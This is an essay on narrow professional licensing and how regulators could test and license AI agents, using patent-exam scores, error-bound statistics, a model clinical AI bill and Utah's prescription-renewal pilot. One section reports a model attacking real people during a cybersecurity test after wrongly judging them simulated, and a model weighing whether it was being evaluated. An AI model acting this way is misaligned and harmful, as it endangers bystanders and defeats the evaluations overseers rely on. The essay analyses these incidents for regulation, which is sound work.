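Earlier research had mostly found nurse practitioners and physicians about equal. In a 2005 review of the trials, Laurant and colleagues reported similar results for patients, but warned that only one study was large enough to establish equivalent care. Some trials compared fewer than ten nurse practitioners with fewer than ten physicians, and most followed patients for a year or less. Currie and Zhang (2025) used far more data, from VHA primary care between 2005 and early 2017, and found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, taken together, may do no worse than physicians.

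Differences in patients and supervision help reconcile these findings. Most of the earlier studies covered primary care, where many visits are routine, whereas emergency departments must treat whoever arrives. Even in emergency departments, Chan and Chen found a smaller gap in length of stay and cost for patients with fewer other illnesses and less severe conditions. Nearly all of Currie and Zhang's data come from before the 2016 change, when physicians still largely oversaw the work. Their result supports a narrow license with supervision, while Chan and Chen's points to the risk of removing supervision without excluding the hardest cases.

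Cost also depends on which cases nurse practitioners take. Chan and Chen estimated that giving them a quarter of emergency patients, with a typical mix of cases, would cost the VHA a net $129 million a year, even though they earn half as much as physicians. If they took the least complicated quarter instead, the net cost would be about a fifth of that.

The two professions also overlap a lot in productivity. If one nurse practitioner and one physician were picked at random, the nurse practitioner would be more productive up to 38 percent of the time. Within either profession, replacing a provider at the 75th percentile of productivity with one at the 25th would add about $900,000 a year in medical spending, roughly three times the average gap between the professions. A regulator can therefore tell fairly little about a provider from the type of license, and has to look at individual records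 to find out who does good work.

### Do patent attorneys get better results?

There seems to be no good study comparing applications handled by patent agents with similar ones handled by patent attorneys, which would be the obvious test of the patent agent model. *Grant Rate by Size and Representation* (Crouch, 2021) examined 30,000 recently completed applications and found that applicants without a practitioner got patents much less often. But it counted patent agents and patent attorneys together, and fewer than 1 percent of the applicants had neither.

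*Getting Patents*, a working paper on patent office decisions, shows that the quality of the representative strongly affects the chance of a grant. It uses "patent agent" for all representatives, including those some countries call patent attorneys, so it does not answer the question either.

A useful study would have to deal with the problem that Chan and Chen faced, since clients with valuable inventions may prefer a patent attorney. It would also need a better measure than the grant rate, because a practitioner can get more patents granted by claiming less, and a client may not discover how little her patent covers until a competitor copies the product. Until then, the case for patent agents' quality rests on the patent office's opinion of its own register and on clients' willingness to keep hiring them.

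### Higher prices, and what clients get for them

Estimates of the share of American jobs that require a license range from a quarter to a third. Many economists distrust licensing because it limits the number of people who can offer a service, which lets license holders charge more. Chan and Chen, summarizing this research, report that licensed workers earn more as a result. There is little modern evidence on whether the extra pay reflects better work or less competition.

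The people who decide who gets a license often have a stake in the decision. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who has written a book on licensing boards, says that members of the profession mostly run these boards. She watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue a programmer who sold software that recognized banned visitors' faces at schools and hospitals. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a license. He told her that the months he would have needed to get one effectively shut down his business. The same board also pursued someone for installing a neighbor's doorbell camera.

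Allensworth's cases are anecdotes she chose to make a point, but Washington's bar had the same conflict of interest when its members lobbied against legal technicians.

Supporters of licensing reply that clients get more protection for the higher price. Two studies found that the first licensing rules for midwives, in the early twentieth century, reduced deaths among mothers and babies. Licensing also gives clients recourse when things go wrong, which a cheaper, unlicensed helper might not offer. States that let paralegals work independently generally require them to hold clients' money in trust accounts and to pay into a fund that protects clients. Washington's technicians must carry malpractice insurance of at least $100,000 per claim, although the state does not require lawyers to carry any.

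The midwifery studies compare licensing with no licensing, but a narrow license usually opens a field that is already closed to everyone without a full license, so it should increase competition. Research on states that gave nurse practitioners more freedom is mixed, though some studies found that patients received more care, and one found better access to mental health treatment. New license holders can also become incumbents. Utah's committee has already discussed competition from the free community advocates as an obstacle for its paralegal practitioners.

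### What the successful licenses have in common

There are so few programs, and hardly any controlled comparisons, that the evidence can only suggest why some narrow licenses last. Utah's committee ran into this problem while drafting its recommendations, when one member objected that nobody had defined a "successful" program and the co-chair proposed deleting the word.

Demand from clients who can pay probably matters most. Patent applicants routinely pay thousands of dollars for drafting. Utah's tenants and debtors need help at least as badly but cannot pay $200 an hour for it. The immigration program partly avoids this problem by working through nonprofits, which may have other sources of income.

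Training for a narrow license has to take less time and money than the license is worth. A patent agent usually already has a science or engineering degree, and then has to pass one exam and pay a few hundred dollars in fees. Washington State required the equivalent of a year and a half of full-time supervised work from people who would then serve clients of modest means. The four states that Utah's committee regards as successful (Arizona, Colorado, Minnesota and Oregon) all let experienced paralegals skip the degree requirement.

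A license's scope also needs to be broad enough for the holder to finish a useful piece of work and clear enough that opponents cannot keep challenging it. Colorado confines its paralegals to family law, but it recently let them do more in the courtroom because judges were frustrated with the earlier limits. Arizona's list of prohibited tasks seems easier to work with than Utah's reliance on forms, though nobody has compared the two directly.

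Some clients will need more than the license allows, and they should be able to move to a lawyer without paying for the same work twice. This worked well at Washington firms that employed technicians, where lawyers took over the work outside the technicians' scope. One lawyer who took a technician's client to trial found most of the paperwork already done. Utah's committee heard that clients sometimes end up paying a lawyer anyway because the practitioner has to stop at the limits of the license. Referral also depends on lawyers' goodwill. One Washington lawyer refused to speak to the technician on the other side, and the court commissioner had to make them work out the orders in the courtroom.

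None of this protects a license from the institution that runs it. Washington's technicians depended on a court that reversed its position after two retirements, and the immigration representatives depended on an office that lost its staff. The patent office has more reason to support its practitioners, because its examiners need usable applications from them.

Washington struggled to find enough people willing to train, but an AI developer could put one model through the tests and operators could then run thousands of instances of it. A regulator could charge those companies for the cost of oversight. Staying within the license's scope and referring other cases would be as hard as before. An AI agent licensed to handle simple divorces would still have to notice that a couple owned a business, and a lawyer would have to be willing to take over the case.

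## What an examination shows about a person and about a model

The patent office registers people without ever seeing them draft a claim. It decides that clients can rely on a candidate based on her degree, her answers to a hundred multiple-choice questions, her past conduct and an oath. The same evidence would be worth much less for an AI agent, because a test score predicts less about a model than about a person. However, an AI agent can be tested in ways that a person can't.

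### From application to oath

A candidate must first show that she can understand inventions. Some technical degrees, which the USPTO calls Category A, automatically qualify her to take the examination, as IPWatchdog's *USPTO Expands Category A Patent Bar Admission Criteria* (2026) explains. The USPTO added biomedical science to the category in August 2026. It usually checks an application within four weeks and then gives the candidate about 90 days to take the examination at a commercial test center.

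A candidate answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, in two three-hour sessions. Ten are unscored trial questions, and she needs 63 of the other 90, or 70 percent, to pass. According to the USPTO's *Registration examination*, the questions cover material that includes the Manual of Patent Examining Procedure, the office's guide for its own examiners. She can consult the reference texts on the screen, but with about three and a half minutes per question, she has no time to learn the rules from scratch.

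The office also asks about her background. A candidate with a character issue to resolve pays an application fee of $1,806 instead of the usual $118. After she passes, the office publishes her name and postal address and gives the public 45 days to comment on her character. If nothing bad turns up and she has sent in her oath and registration fee, she can expect her certificate about three months after the examination.

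A patent agent's degree is evidence that she can follow an engineer's explanation of an invention such as a pump. It also determines which patents she can handle, since a design degree alone qualifies her only for design patents. The examination is evidence that she can find and apply the office's rules, but it does not test drafting, which takes most of the skill in the job. The character review is weaker evidence. It may catch people with a record of misconduct, but if nobody responds to the notice within 45 days, that could simply mean that nobody who knew her saw it. Her oath is a personal promise that the office can discipline her for breaking, but it is not evidence of her ability.

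### Why 63 right answers are enough for a person

Abilities tend to occur together in people. Someone who can work through 90 questions on patent procedure can almost certainly also read a client's email, notice that a drawing is missing and ask for help when she is confused. The office does not test for these abilities because nearly everyone with an engineering degree has them.

The questions also cover only a sample of the rules. A person can't know which rules will come up, so she has to study most of them, and her score is some evidence of whether she knows the ones the examination left out. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) notes that most people who take the American bar examination, the test for a full law license, spend weeks to months preparing specifically for it.

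The patent office can also tolerate some mistakes in whom it licenses. It requires no supervised practice, whereas Washington State at first required 3,000 hours from its legal technicians. But a new patent agent still has to persuade somebody to hire her, and examiners will object to poor applications. A bad agent can harm only as many clients as one person can serve, while a bad model could serve thousands before anyone noticed.

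### How models do on professional tests

Models began passing these examinations several years ago. In 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the multiple-choice part of the bar examination. The right answer was among its top two choices 71 percent of the time. They predicted that a model would soon pass. NWSidebar's *Top Marks Achieved by Patent AI Tool* (2023) reported that a patent firm's AI tool had passed the US patent examination and scored higher than the average human candidate.

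Later models did even better. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 93.4 percent on a certification examination in US privacy law, where 83.3 percent is a definite pass. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best human scores on all four Indian multiple-choice law examinations. Multiple-choice tests in medicine are now too easy to be much use for comparing models. A regulator that asked only for a passing score would therefore reject few of the leading models.

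The same models can be surprisingly weak in areas close to their strengths. On the privacy examination, most did worst on state law. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote long answers for another Indian law examination, and all five graders scored it below the human comparison on practice and procedure. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), an older OpenAI model, o1, took questions from the European patent attorney examination. It answered questions 6, 7, 9 and 10 perfectly, but of the first five it got only the fourth right. A human candidate with those results would probably have skipped a chapter when studying. A model's errors may have no such simple explanation, which would make it hard to guess what else it will get wrong.

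Models show the same unevenness in patent work. *PatRe* (2026) tested models on writing examiners' objections and applicants' replies. The models imitated the language of patent examination very well but struggled to reason carefully from the evidence in earlier patents. This is dangerous for a client, who can judge whether a reply sounds professional but usually not whether its argument is right.

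*PatentAgentBench* (October 2026) comes closer to a patent agent's job because it includes drafting. Experts set 80 points out of 100 as the mark of a usable draft. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced usable drafts in 76.7 percent of cases when it worked through a program called Codex, and in 53.3 percent when it worked through another called Hermes. The average scores were almost identical, at 84.7 and 85.0, but they left out cases that ended without a score, which the pass rate counted as failures. A regulator that looked only at the averages would have missed a large difference between two services running on the same model. It would have to test the whole service that the operator offers instead of relying on the developer's score for the model.

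### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The most ambitious recent test is in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. The system had to find the relevant facts itself, rather than being given them all as in a multiple-choice question.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how this works. The system or a physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate AI model has the full case file and gives out only what the diagnostician requests. If the real patient never had a particular test, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track.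 Another model then grades the diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, since at that level the patient's treatment would stay much the same.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, another argues against the most likely one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

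The 2026 study took 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added a second group of everyday emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

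These are big differences, and the one on typical cases matters more for licensing, because an AI agent would mostly see typical patients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, though, because they were generalists working alone, and in practice they would send many of the very hard cases to a specialist. In the 2025 version, all the patients in the hard cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The simulations also don't show whether real patients would do better. Microsoft plans to find out more at a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

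As with the patent drafts, the score reflects a combination of model and software. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with a further gain from Microsoft's panel of doctors. In the 2025 version, the panel raised the accuracy of models from several developers by an average of 11 percentage points.

Models have outperformed doctors on the final diagnosis in other medical studies too. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 percent of emergency cases, against 55 percent for physicians. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) includes the study's own caveat that the model worked from text alone, while doctors also have to interpret images, sounds and body language.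 A model that gets the final answer right may also be weak at an earlier step. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes an April study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possibilities beforehand, which matters because a doctor who doesn't think of a dangerous condition won't order the test for it.

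### Practice questions and good behavior

A model may already have been trained on the examination questions. *IPEval* (2024), a set of test questions for AI models, includes questions from the US patent examination, which a developer could easily include in training data by accident. People also practice on old questions, but they can memorize only a limited number. To address this problem, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest, which is good evidence that it was not relying on memorized answers. A licensing body would also need new questions and would have to keep them secret from developers.

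It is harder to know whether a model will behave the same way after the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the 96 percent figure.

People also behave better when an examiner is watching, as in a driving test. But a patent agent can still lose the license after passing the exam. The patent office also knows roughly how people behave when nobody is watching, and it has much less experience with models.

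In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the institute, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An ethics examination would have been nearly useless here, because the model could give the right answer and then do the opposite.

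Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be better at detecting tests. A licensing body would see the same good scores in either case, so it also needs evidence from real work.

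### Examination, supervised cases, then a license

One proposal for clinical AI asks for that evidence. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. (Eric Bressman, also at the institute, had already argued for licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians.)

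Bergman's example is an AI agent providing primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The agent would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty examinations. Then, like a new doctor in residency, it would see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a license for a defined scope in that clinic, lasting a year or two. It might, for instance, take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe drugs without a clinician. It would hand over cases that were serious or outside its scope.

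The human median is probably a weak standard for a model, although it sounds demanding. Half of human candidates score below it, and many of them become good doctors because they have abilities that the examination doesn't measure. A model could score far above it and still lack some of those abilities. The supervised cases therefore matter most, and Bergman did not say how many there should be.

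### What a clean record establishes

Suppose that an AI agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction *p* of its cases, and that a mistake in one case does not make a mistake in the next more or less likely. Its chance of getting through *n* cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, one can ask how high *p* could be before such a run became implausible. The usual cutoff is a chance of 5 percent:

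(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. If the true error rate were any higher, a clean run would have less than a one in twenty chance. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a clean run of that length can't show that.

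| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Mistakes this would still allow in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Instances of one model might handle a million cases in a few years, more than any patent agent will handle in her career. An AI agent's record of 250 cases without a serious mistake would be compatible with about 5,700 serious mistakes if the agent had prepared all of the roughly 475,000 patent applications filed in fiscal year 2025. With a record of 30,000 such cases, the figure would be 48.

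Whether that is acceptable depends on the mistake and how often people make it. An inventor can lose her patent because of a missed deadline, but an awkward sentence does her no harm. A regulator would have to define a serious mistake before the trial began, or the operator would be tempted to define it afterward.

The trial can continue after one mistake, but it must run longer. One mistake in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the AI agent would need about 4,700 cases, instead of 3,000, to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

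The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the rate is below 1 in 500. Missed mistakes would be a serious problem in patent work, where claims that are too narrow can go unnoticed for years. At half an hour per case, careful review of 30,000 cases would also take one reviewer more than seven years of full-time work.

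### Rare cases and new clinics

An average error rate can hide a type of case that the AI agent always gets wrong. Suppose one divorce in a thousand involves a business that its owner has hidden from the court, and the AI agent never notices. Its overall error rate from this cause is 1 in 1,000, just low enough to be compatible with 3,000 error-free cases. A sample of 3,000 cases would include about three such divorces on average, with a 5 percent chance of including none. Even if an AI agent handled three of them correctly, the exact formula would only put its error rate on hidden businesses below 63 percent.

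A regulator can partly address this by choosing test cases deliberately, though only for types of case that someone has thought of. For example, it could give the AI agent 300 simulated divorces with hidden businesses. If the agent handled them all without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type would fall to 1 percent.

The cases may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 3,000 supervised cases come from 30 companies, each of which files a hundred similar applications. If the AI agent tends to get a company's applications either all right or all wrong, the trial contains closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound is almost 10 percent. Running 300 instances side by side does not help, because they all share the same model and therefore the same weaknesses.

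Finally, the bound applies only to cases like those in the trial. An AI agent that did well in a rural clinic may see sicker patients at a city hospital. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients. For this reason, he wants each health system to measure results on its own, and his proposal ties the license to one setting.

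The mix of cases can change even if the AI agent isn't moved. Rules change, as the one on foreign applicants did in July 2026. Clients learn what the AI agent is good at and bring it different problems. A clinic would probably give an AI agent the healthier patients during a trial, as emergency departments do with nurse practitioners. If the clinic later sent it everyone, the AI agent's clean record would be weak evidence of how well it handles sicker patients.

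### Tests that no person could take

A human candidate gets one set of questions at a time. The patent office normally makes her wait between attempts and petition for permission after the fifth, but it has waived both requirements for now, so she can try again after 30 days. An AI agent could answer 10,000 new questions in an afternoon. A person who was asked the same question repeatedly would soon recognize it and get bored, but the regulator could ask an agent the same question a hundred times, or change only the client's name or the order of the facts, to see whether the answer stays the same.

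This kind of testing is cheap. In the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, running the model cost about 15 cents a case, so 30,000 simulated cases would have cost about $4,500. Automatic grading keeps the price down and seems reasonably accurate. Physicians checked 112 of the grader's decisions and disagreed with five, mostly because the grader had been too strict. However, although the AI agent would have to see real patients, the resulting bound would apply to simulated ones.

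Unlimited testing can also mislead. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an AI agent, each with an error rate at the upper bound. Each has a 5 percent chance of a clean run by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the developer reports only that version, the regulator will license an AI agent no better than the ones that failed. A licensing body should therefore require developers to register every attempt in advance and should count the failures.

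The regulator could also replay old cases. The patent office has records of its examiners' objections and practitioners' replies. It could give an AI agent the papers up to the first objection, ask for a reply and have an experienced patent practitioner compare that reply with what happened. If the case had been published, the office would have to make sure the file was too recent to be in the model's training data. A replay can't show how the examiner would have responded to a different reply, although a simulated examiner might help, much as the made-up test results did in the Microsoft study.

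Replays are especially useful after something goes wrong. When a patent agent makes a bad mistake, the office can ask her to explain it, but it can't put her back in the same situation with no memory of what happened. Järviniemi and colleagues could do almost that with Mythos 5. They reran the incident many times, changing the circumstances, and learned that the attack had not been a one-off accident. They also found similar problems in other developers' models, which a disciplinary hearing about one model would have missed.

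A developer can change a model overnight, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests after every update. The regulator would then know how the updated model performs, but would still have to decide whether it should keep the old one's license. When the patent office updated its examination in September 2026, it closed the test for six days, and only new candidates had to take the new version. A regulator could have tested every licensed AI agent on the new questions in those six days.

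## Grades of permission in laws and proposals for clinical AI

Graded permissions for AI agents are more developed in medicine than in any other profession. The most complete plan is a model bill that the Cicero Institute, a policy group, wrote for state legislatures. Utah has no such law, but since January 2026 it has let one company's AI agent renew prescriptions, with doctors checking the first cases.

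### Four roles and five kinds of condition

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), published as version 2.0 in August, grades a service by what the AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is. It defines four roles, which amount to autonomy levels:

- Informational AI gives people data but does not suggest a specific clinical action.
- Advisory AI analyzes a particular patient's data and suggests diagnoses or treatments, and a person decides what to do.
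- Supervised autonomous AI carries out a clinical action, such as prescribing a drug, while a licensed human supervises and can step in.
- Fully autonomous AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human having to supervise each case.

The bill sorts conditions into preventive, chronic, non-critical, critical and time-sensitive. A critical condition will probably kill or permanently harm the patient without prompt treatment, and a time-sensitive condition is likely to worsen rapidly if treatment is delayed. The category depends on what the service could reasonably have known at the time, so an operator would not break the law just because apparent indigestion turned out to be a heart attack.

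The role and the condition together determine whether the operator needs a license and which "autonomy modifier" it carries, from L1 to L3:

| | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

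There is also an L0, for exempt services whose operators want a license anyway, for example so that they can bill insurers directly.

An app that looks at a woman's age and family history and suggests that she ask her doctor about a mammogram is giving preventive advice, so it needs no license. If the app ordered the mammogram itself under a doctor's supervision, its operator would need an L2. A service that renews blood pressure prescriptions deals with a chronic condition, so it would be L2 while a doctor supervised it and L3 once it worked alone. A hospital program that warns staff about sepsis gives advice about a critical condition, so it falls under L1.

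The sepsis program is harder to place than the grid suggests. Under the bill's detailed rules, it needs a license only if people rely on its advice as a substitute for their own judgment. But the bill defines advisory AI as AI whose output does not substitute for that judgment, so on a literal reading no service could be L1. The drafters presumably meant programs that are supposed to advise but that busy staff simply obey. Those programs are worth regulating, but an operator would have to find out what nurses do when the alarm goes off to know whether it had one, because it could not tell from its own software.

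The patient's condition also has little effect on the grade. A fully autonomous service that orders flu shots and one that treats heart attacks would both be L3. They would have to be distinguished by their scopes of practice, which the bill relies heavily on the applicant to define. A task is within scope if it fits the license's class and modifier, meets the standard of care, and matches the intended use and performance limits that the applicant submitted. The patent office wrote one scope for all patent agents, whereas each applicant under this bill would propose its own. That makes sense for services that differ so much, but a patient who saw "L3" on a license would learn little about what the service may do.

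Each license also has a class. Class A covers clinical services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice. Class B covers software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring that does not involve diagnosis. The prescription service might hold a Class A license with an L2 modifier.

Class A is the most controversial of the three. States license medical professionals, but the federal government regulates medical technology, and software that practices medicine could count as either. The institute answers that the state would regulate the service and not the code. This may not satisfy the FDA, and by its own terms the bill cannot authorize anything federal law expressly prohibits. A state license would not protect an AI company from federal law the way the federal license in *Sperry* protected patent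 agents from state law.

### Two years on a provisional license

Every new operator would start with a provisional license, normally for at least two years. During that time, the state could limit which counties the operator serves, how many patients it treats and for which conditions. The state could also require doctors to confirm a set number of cases before the AI agent acted without them. To get a full license, the operator would have to show that its service did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. It could apply early if the evidence was already clear.

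An operator could use data from the provisional period to petition for a higher modifier, such as L3 instead of L2, and would again have to match or beat human benchmarks. However, outcomes under supervision reflect the supervisor's corrections. If a doctor stops ten dangerous prescriptions, the patients do well and the outcome data don't show the AI agent's errors. A regulator considering an L3 would need to know what the AI agent proposed before the doctor changed anything.

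The limits on place and patient numbers have a large exception. An operator could treat any consenting patient in the state who had a doctor's referral or attestation and belonged to one of several "high-need" groups. These include people who have several chronic conditions, are terminally ill or cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough, and all residents of federally designated shortage areas. The cap on patient numbers might therefore restrict little in much of the rural United States.

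The exception is defensible because these patients have the fewest alternatives. But it would admit some of the sickest people in the state while the regulator knew least about the service. An error rate measured on the service's ordinary patients would not apply to them. The state could still limit which conditions the service treated and require doctors to review its decisions.

Patients would also have to know what was treating them. An L2 operator would have to tell patients that they could ask for a human review, perhaps at extra cost. Before an L3 service began, patients would have to acknowledge that no human routinely oversaw it. The bill would ban advertisements during a clinical encounter, and regulators could investigate an operator that sent unusually many patients to an affiliated pharmacy.

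### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's program resembles an L2 license moving toward L3. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing new services. One of these companies is Doctronic, which offers chatbot medical advice and video appointments with doctors. The office's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic (2026) sets out the terms, which both sides signed in October 2025. They last one year and can be extended once, by up to another year.

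Utah's licensing division promised not to punish Doctronic for unlawful practice as long as it kept to the agreement, which the state's AI office can end at any time for any reason. Legally, this is not a license. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the distinction matters little. He told the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), carried by ABC News, that Utah had crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license".

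A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If nothing looks wrong, it can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor.

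The agreement lists 192 drugs, including acetaminophen and vitamin E. Many treat high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression or asthma, and several are contraceptives. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs on the list low risk. According to the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

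A few drugs on the list were riskier, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected, the office proposed dropping flecainide. For patients on blood thinners, it proposed that the AI agent ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before every refill, and send anyone who answered yes to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals seem to conflict with the office's statement that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

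A list of drugs defines an unusually clear scope of practice, since any pharmacist can check whether a drug is on it. But the same pill can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another, and the AI agent may not have the information to tell whether a given patient is at risk. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably show last month's kidney test or that a hospital stopped a drug whose prescription is still active.

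The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's medical records or give the patient a free video appointment. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients declined. The office's memo acknowledged that records matter most for chronic disease, which is what the program treats, but argued that ordinary care often falls short too. Utah pharmacists may give emergency refills from their own records, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills without looking closely.

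That comparison is a fair way to judge whether patients would be worse off with Doctronic. It is less convincing as a standard for an AI agent, because one agent may miss the same thing in every patient, while hurried doctors miss different things.

### What 250 patients can show

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. The table's last column applies the 3/*n* bound to serious errors, as in the discussion of examinations, assuming that the doctors catch all such errors and that each patient has one renewal.

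| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Upper bound after a clean phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward | 0.24% |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Falls slowly |

The most important change comes after the first 250 patients, when prescriptions can go out before a doctor has seen them. But even with no errors in those 250 cases, the true error rate could still be more than 1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 error-free cases, and at phase three's sampling rate, it would take 300,000 to 600,000 renewals to collect that many.

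Phase two may be weaker than this. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of the cases in that phase. They would have reviewed about 350 patients by its end, which gives a bound of roughly 0.9 percent.

There is much less evidence on any one drug. With 192 drugs, 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug. Even ten renewals of a blood thinner without an error would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate for that drug.

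In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. After a second doctor reviewed those remaining cases, at least one doctor had approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The doctors thought that 31 percent of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI office welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

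The 97 percent agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the rate but not lower it, and it would not have caught renewals that the first doctor approved too easily. A better test would give the second doctor a random sample of all cases, without the AI agent's recommendation or the first doctor's opinion. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

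Still, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI agent about as often as they agreed with each other.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If it covered all 250 patients in phase one, with one request each, the AI agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have approved on the information available. That would put the upper bound on the rate of such renewals at about 6 percent. These were probably not serious errors, since a doctor's request for a blood test doesn't mean the patient was harmed. The AI office said in a status report about three months after the launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most.

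The state therefore has an agreement rate, but it also needs a rate of serious errors, which it would have to define and count separately. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists measures such as the agreement rate but sets no passing score. The state did better with its second company, Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI agent in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both fail the first test, if the state counts agreement the same way for both companies. Legion's AI agent could pass that test with four disagreements in 250, which gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on its true disagreement rate.

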